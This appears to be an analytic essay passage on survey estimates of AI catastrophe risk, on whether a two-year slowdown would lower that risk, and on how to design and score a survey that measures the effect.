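The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median risk of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so the median respondent's band is at most 10 points. If the slowdown would remove a quarter of the risk, the band is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 points. If it would also cause a catastrophe in one of every hundred cases overall, where things would otherwise have gone well, h is 1 point. The risk would then fall by 1.5 points, from 10% to 8.5%.

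### Where the share comes from

Few estimates imply how much of the risk slower progress would remove, and those that do differ widely. In LEAP, the median expert forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5% with no pace stated and 2% after slow progress, which implies that slow progress would remove 60% of the risk. The implied reduction is 80% if the starting point is instead the 10% median forecast for rapid progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario could be a much bigger change than a deliberate two-year delay.

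McAleese's rule of one percentage point a year gives a far smaller share. His 50% risk for 2022 would have fallen to 46% by 2026, and two extra years would remove 2 of those 46 points, or about 4% of the risk.

XPT's superforecasters seem to provide another pair. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median risk of 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, and the same people's median without that assumption was 0.225%. However, Hadshar gives the wording of the later question, which asked for the probability of human extinction and didn't say that AI had to cause it. XPT's superforecasters had already put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, so the higher figure may not reflect any extra danger from AI. (The figure of over 1.5% quoted earlier applies the same rise to the whole group's 0.38%, so it has the same weakness.)

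None of the groups in the table below has estimated the effect of a two-year slowdown, so the shares of 10%, 25% and 50% are assumptions. The value of h is also an assumption, equal to a tenth of each group's present risk. It makes sense for h to be smaller where the present risk is smaller, because someone who thinks AI is rarely dangerous will probably think the same of a careless rival's AI. All figures are in percentage points.

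| Group and event | Present risk | Band at a 10% share | Band at a 25% share | Band at a 50% share | Assumed h | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT's superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.15 |
| LEAP's superforecasters: over 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0 to 0.96 |
| AI Impacts' researchers: extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
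| AI safety leaders: extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 to 10 |

The last column has zeros because h equals the band when the share is 10%. With a smaller share or a larger h, the slowdown would do more harm than good.

LEAP's experts are not in the table because their 60% is for a different kind of slow progress. If a deliberate slowdown could move the world from their average future to their slow one, it would lower their estimate of the risk by 3 points, minus any risk added by imposing it.

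Even the small figures represent a lot of people. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a range of 0.6 percentage points in the probability of losing that many amounts to roughly five million expected deaths. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a participant from the sceptical group who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Which assumption matters most

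The next table starts from the AI researchers' result and changes one thing at a time. In the rows about delay, each year adds 1.25 points to the band and half a point to h, which matches the original result at two years. The lengths of delay come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which describes scenarios in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work, the US government secures one to three years, or strong international cooperation provides ten years.

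| Change | Band | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% risk, 25% share, h of 1 point) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean risk of 18.3% instead of the median | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Extinction only, if that is a fifth of the risk | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Slowdown removes 10% of the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Slowdown removes 50% of the risk | 5 | 4 |
| Delay of nine months | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Delay of ten years | 10 | 5 |
| h of zero | 2.5 | 2.5 |
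| h of 3 points | 2.5 | −0.5 |

(The ten-year band stops at 10 points because it can't exceed the present risk. Reaching that limit means assuming that no case is hopeless.)

Using the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the band, which is a modest change compared with the others.

The definition of the event can change the result by a factor of five or more. XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which uses a much lower threshold, gave many separate risks more than a 10% chance within only five years. The reader can choose the definition in advance, without further research.

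Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 would also triple the superforecasters' ceiling but barely change the AI experts'. When the 78 superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%.

The result depends most on whose risk estimate one uses. At the same 25% share, the safety leaders' band is about 65 times as large as the XPT superforecasters' band for extinction. Part of that gap arises because the two groups forecast different events, but the concerned and sceptical groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' project answered the same question and still ended at 20% and 0.12%.

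Once a reader has chosen a group and an event, the share is the biggest uncertainty. The band varies fivefold across the assumed shares, and would vary twentyfold between the 4% and 80% implied by existing estimates. A longer delay affects the band only by removing a larger share, so the length of the delay isn't a separate uncertainty. The net result also depends on h, which determines whether the slowdown helps at all. In the researchers' case, it stops helping once h exceeds 2.5 points.

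Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the concerned and sceptical participants' risk estimates, so another round of debate probably won't narrow it much. Asking about the share may be more useful, because hardly anyone has done so.

### What the preference split adds

For a respondent who was thinking only about catastrophe, a preferred pace gives the sign of the net change but not its size.

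The split among AI Impacts' respondents therefore can't narrow the ranges in the table, even if all of them were thinking only about catastrophe. Suppose the 34% who chose "slower" in December 2024 expect a two-year slowdown to reduce the risk by 3 points, those who chose "current" expect no change, and the 34% who chose "faster" expect an increase of 1 point. The average is then a fall of about 0.7 points. If the "slower" group instead expects a reduction of 1 point and the "faster" group an increase of 3, the average is a rise of about 0.7 points. The split is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether respondents on average expect a slowdown to reduce the risk.

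### A question that would measure the band

A survey could measure the band with one description and three short questions:

> Two worlds are identical until the end of 2027. In both, every country with a leading AI project has negotiated a treaty, and one undecided vote will settle whether it takes effect on 1 January 2028. In World A, the treaty fails, and AI capabilities improve at whatever rate you expect without a deliberate slowdown. In World B, the treaty passes, and for four years limits on computing power make capabilities improve half as fast in every project. Inspections work and nobody cheats. The limits then end gradually, and each new level of capability arrives two years later than in World A. The treaty does not restrict alignment research, security work or lawmaking, and governments do not deliberately slow AI at any other time in either world. A catastrophe means that more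 than a tenth of the people alive on some date are dead five years later, with the five years ending by 31 December 2100, and that this would not have happened without the actions, advice or failure of an AI system. What is the probability of a catastrophe in World A? What is it in World B? What is the probability that a catastrophe happens in World B but would not have happened in World A?

The same person answers all three questions because people disagree so much about the level of risk. The safety leaders' estimates had a standard deviation of about 24 points. If a separate group answered for each world and the answers varied that much, the survey would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. When each person answers for both worlds, their general optimism or pessimism affects both answers and mostly cancels out of the difference between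 them.

The slowdown depends on an undecided vote, which has little to do with how hard AI is to build or how competent governments are. If the question were only "suppose governments slow AI", respondents might imagine unusually capable governments in one world and ordinary ones in the other. However, people in a world one vote away from a treaty are probably more afraid of AI than people in ours. A respondent's answer for World A may therefore differ from her usual estimate of the risk, and the survey should ask for that estimate separately.

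The question includes the assumption that nobody cheats so that respondents only have to estimate what the treaty would achieve, not whether it would hold. This assumption also rules out one of the most common fears about slowing down, that a less careful developer would take the lead. A second version of the question, in which one named country stays outside the treaty, would show how much that fear adds to h.

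Halving the rate of AI progress for four years produces two years' worth of progress, so the delay is two years. Stating both figures prevents one respondent from imagining a delay of nine months while another imagines ten years. The description also exempts alignment research, because someone who thought the treaty slowed that too would see much less benefit in the extra time.

The definition of catastrophe uses LEAP's threshold so that researchers can compare the results with LEAP's, but it replaces "directly caused by AI" with a test of whether the deaths would have happened without AI. A nuclear war that a government starts after a false alarm from an AI system therefore counts. The definition excludes a takeover that leaves almost everyone alive, so the survey needs to repeat the three questions for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The same definition applies to both worlds, which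 avoids the problem with the superforecasters' two questions, only one of which specified AI as the cause.

The more distant the deadline, the less risk a delay merely pushes past it. If a 5% risk were spread evenly from 2028 to 2100, a two-year delay would move only about 0.14 percentage points of it past the 2100 deadline. If the risk were spread evenly over a three-year period instead, the same delay would move about two-thirds of it past the deadline.

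Half of the respondents, chosen at random, should see World B first. People often settle on one number and adjust the next from it, so the order could change the difference they report. Suppose those who see World A first report an average fall of 6 points, and those who see World B first report an average fall of 4. The surveyor would then know that order matters and could publish both figures instead of treating either one as the group's opinion. The survey should also randomise whether people answer in percentages or as "1 in X", since the format can enormously change the answers people give for very small probabilities.

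### Reading the band from the answers

The first two answers give the net fall in risk, and adding the third gives the band:

band = answer 1 − answer 2 + answer 3

Here are five invented respondents. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Respondent | World A | World B | Harm caused by the slowdown | Net fall in risk | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 10% | 8.5% | 1% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
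| Tom | 10% | 10% | 3% | 0 | 3 |
| Ines | 40% | 39% | 0.5% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Karl | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 1 | 1.2 |
| Petra | 5% | 2% | 3% | 3 | 6 |

Tom thinks this slowdown would be useless, yet he puts more in the band than Marta does. He might support a slowdown that avoided the harm he expects. Ines is by far the most worried but thinks two years would hardly help. Karl expects the same net benefit as Ines, though he puts the risk at one-twentieth of her estimate.

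Petra has made a mistake. The catastrophes that the slowdown causes are part of the total in World B, so her third answer can't be larger than her second. An online questionnaire could point this out and let her revise her answers.

Without Petra, the average present risk is 15.5% and the average band is about 2 points. The other four think the slowdown removes 25%, 30%, 4% and 60% of the risk, which averages about 30%. Someone who had only the group averages would take 30% of 15.5% and get 4.6 points. That is more than double the true average, because Ines's estimate accounts for most of the average risk but she thinks the slowdown removes little of it. The same error could affect every row in the table of ranges, even if both the risk level and the share were right.

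### Scoring answers nobody can check in time

Only one of the two worlds can happen, and the deadline is in 2100, so the surveyor can't pay people for forecasting correctly. She can instead use reciprocal scoring, as XPT did, and pay them for how closely they predict another panel's median answers. If that panel's medians are 12%, 10% and 1%, someone who predicted 11%, 9% and 2% is off by a total of 3 percentage points and earns more than someone who is off by 8.

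The predictions need separate boxes on the form, well away from respondents' own estimates, so that nobody reports one as the other. The Forecasting Research Institute initially made that mistake with LEAP's scenarios.

The prediction scores shouldn't determine whose own estimates count most. In the XPT, the 16 superforecasters who were best at this kind of prediction put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters in general. Using only their answers would lower the ceiling by about three-quarters, but they may have scored better partly because superforecasters know each other. Drawing the second panel from people the respondents don't know would help solve that problem.

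Another way to score respondents is to check their forecasts of events in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked whether AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together, the medians imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. A standard score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 16% forecast scores 0.03 if the event doesn't happen and 0.71 if it does.

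Near-term questions need careful wording too. The same survey asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds, and the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because the models were already public.

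Information can also change while a survey is open. From 20 April 2026 until their survey closed, experts forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours, up from a starting figure of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a newer Anthropic model to its results, so panellists who answered late could have known more than those who answered early. Fair scoring would compare only people who had the same information.

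Respondents should say in advance how each of these events would change their estimates of the long-term risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring sign by 2030. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if the sign appeared and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A survey about pace would ask for revised estimates for both worlds, since a sign that alignment is easier than expected could lower the risk and also make extra time less useful.

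The surveyor should survey the same people again in 2030. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project thought that one of the most informative signs would be whether their peers had changed their minds about AI risk. If the respondents had also recorded which events would change their answers, she could check whether they changed them as they had said they would.

The most useful near-term question would be about what alignment researchers can achieve in two ordinary years. Someone who expects two extra years to prevent many catastrophes should usually also expect these researchers to make important progress in any two years. Survey designers could name a problem, such as stopping a dishonest AI debater from winning with an argument too complicated to check, and ask how likely researchers are to solve it by the end of 2029. If the researchers failed, a respondent who said 70% would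 score 0.49 and one who said 20% would score 0.04 (lower is better). A single failure wouldn't prove that extra time is useless, since later researchers may have better tools, but several failures would be a good reason to doubt that two extra years would prevent many catastrophes.
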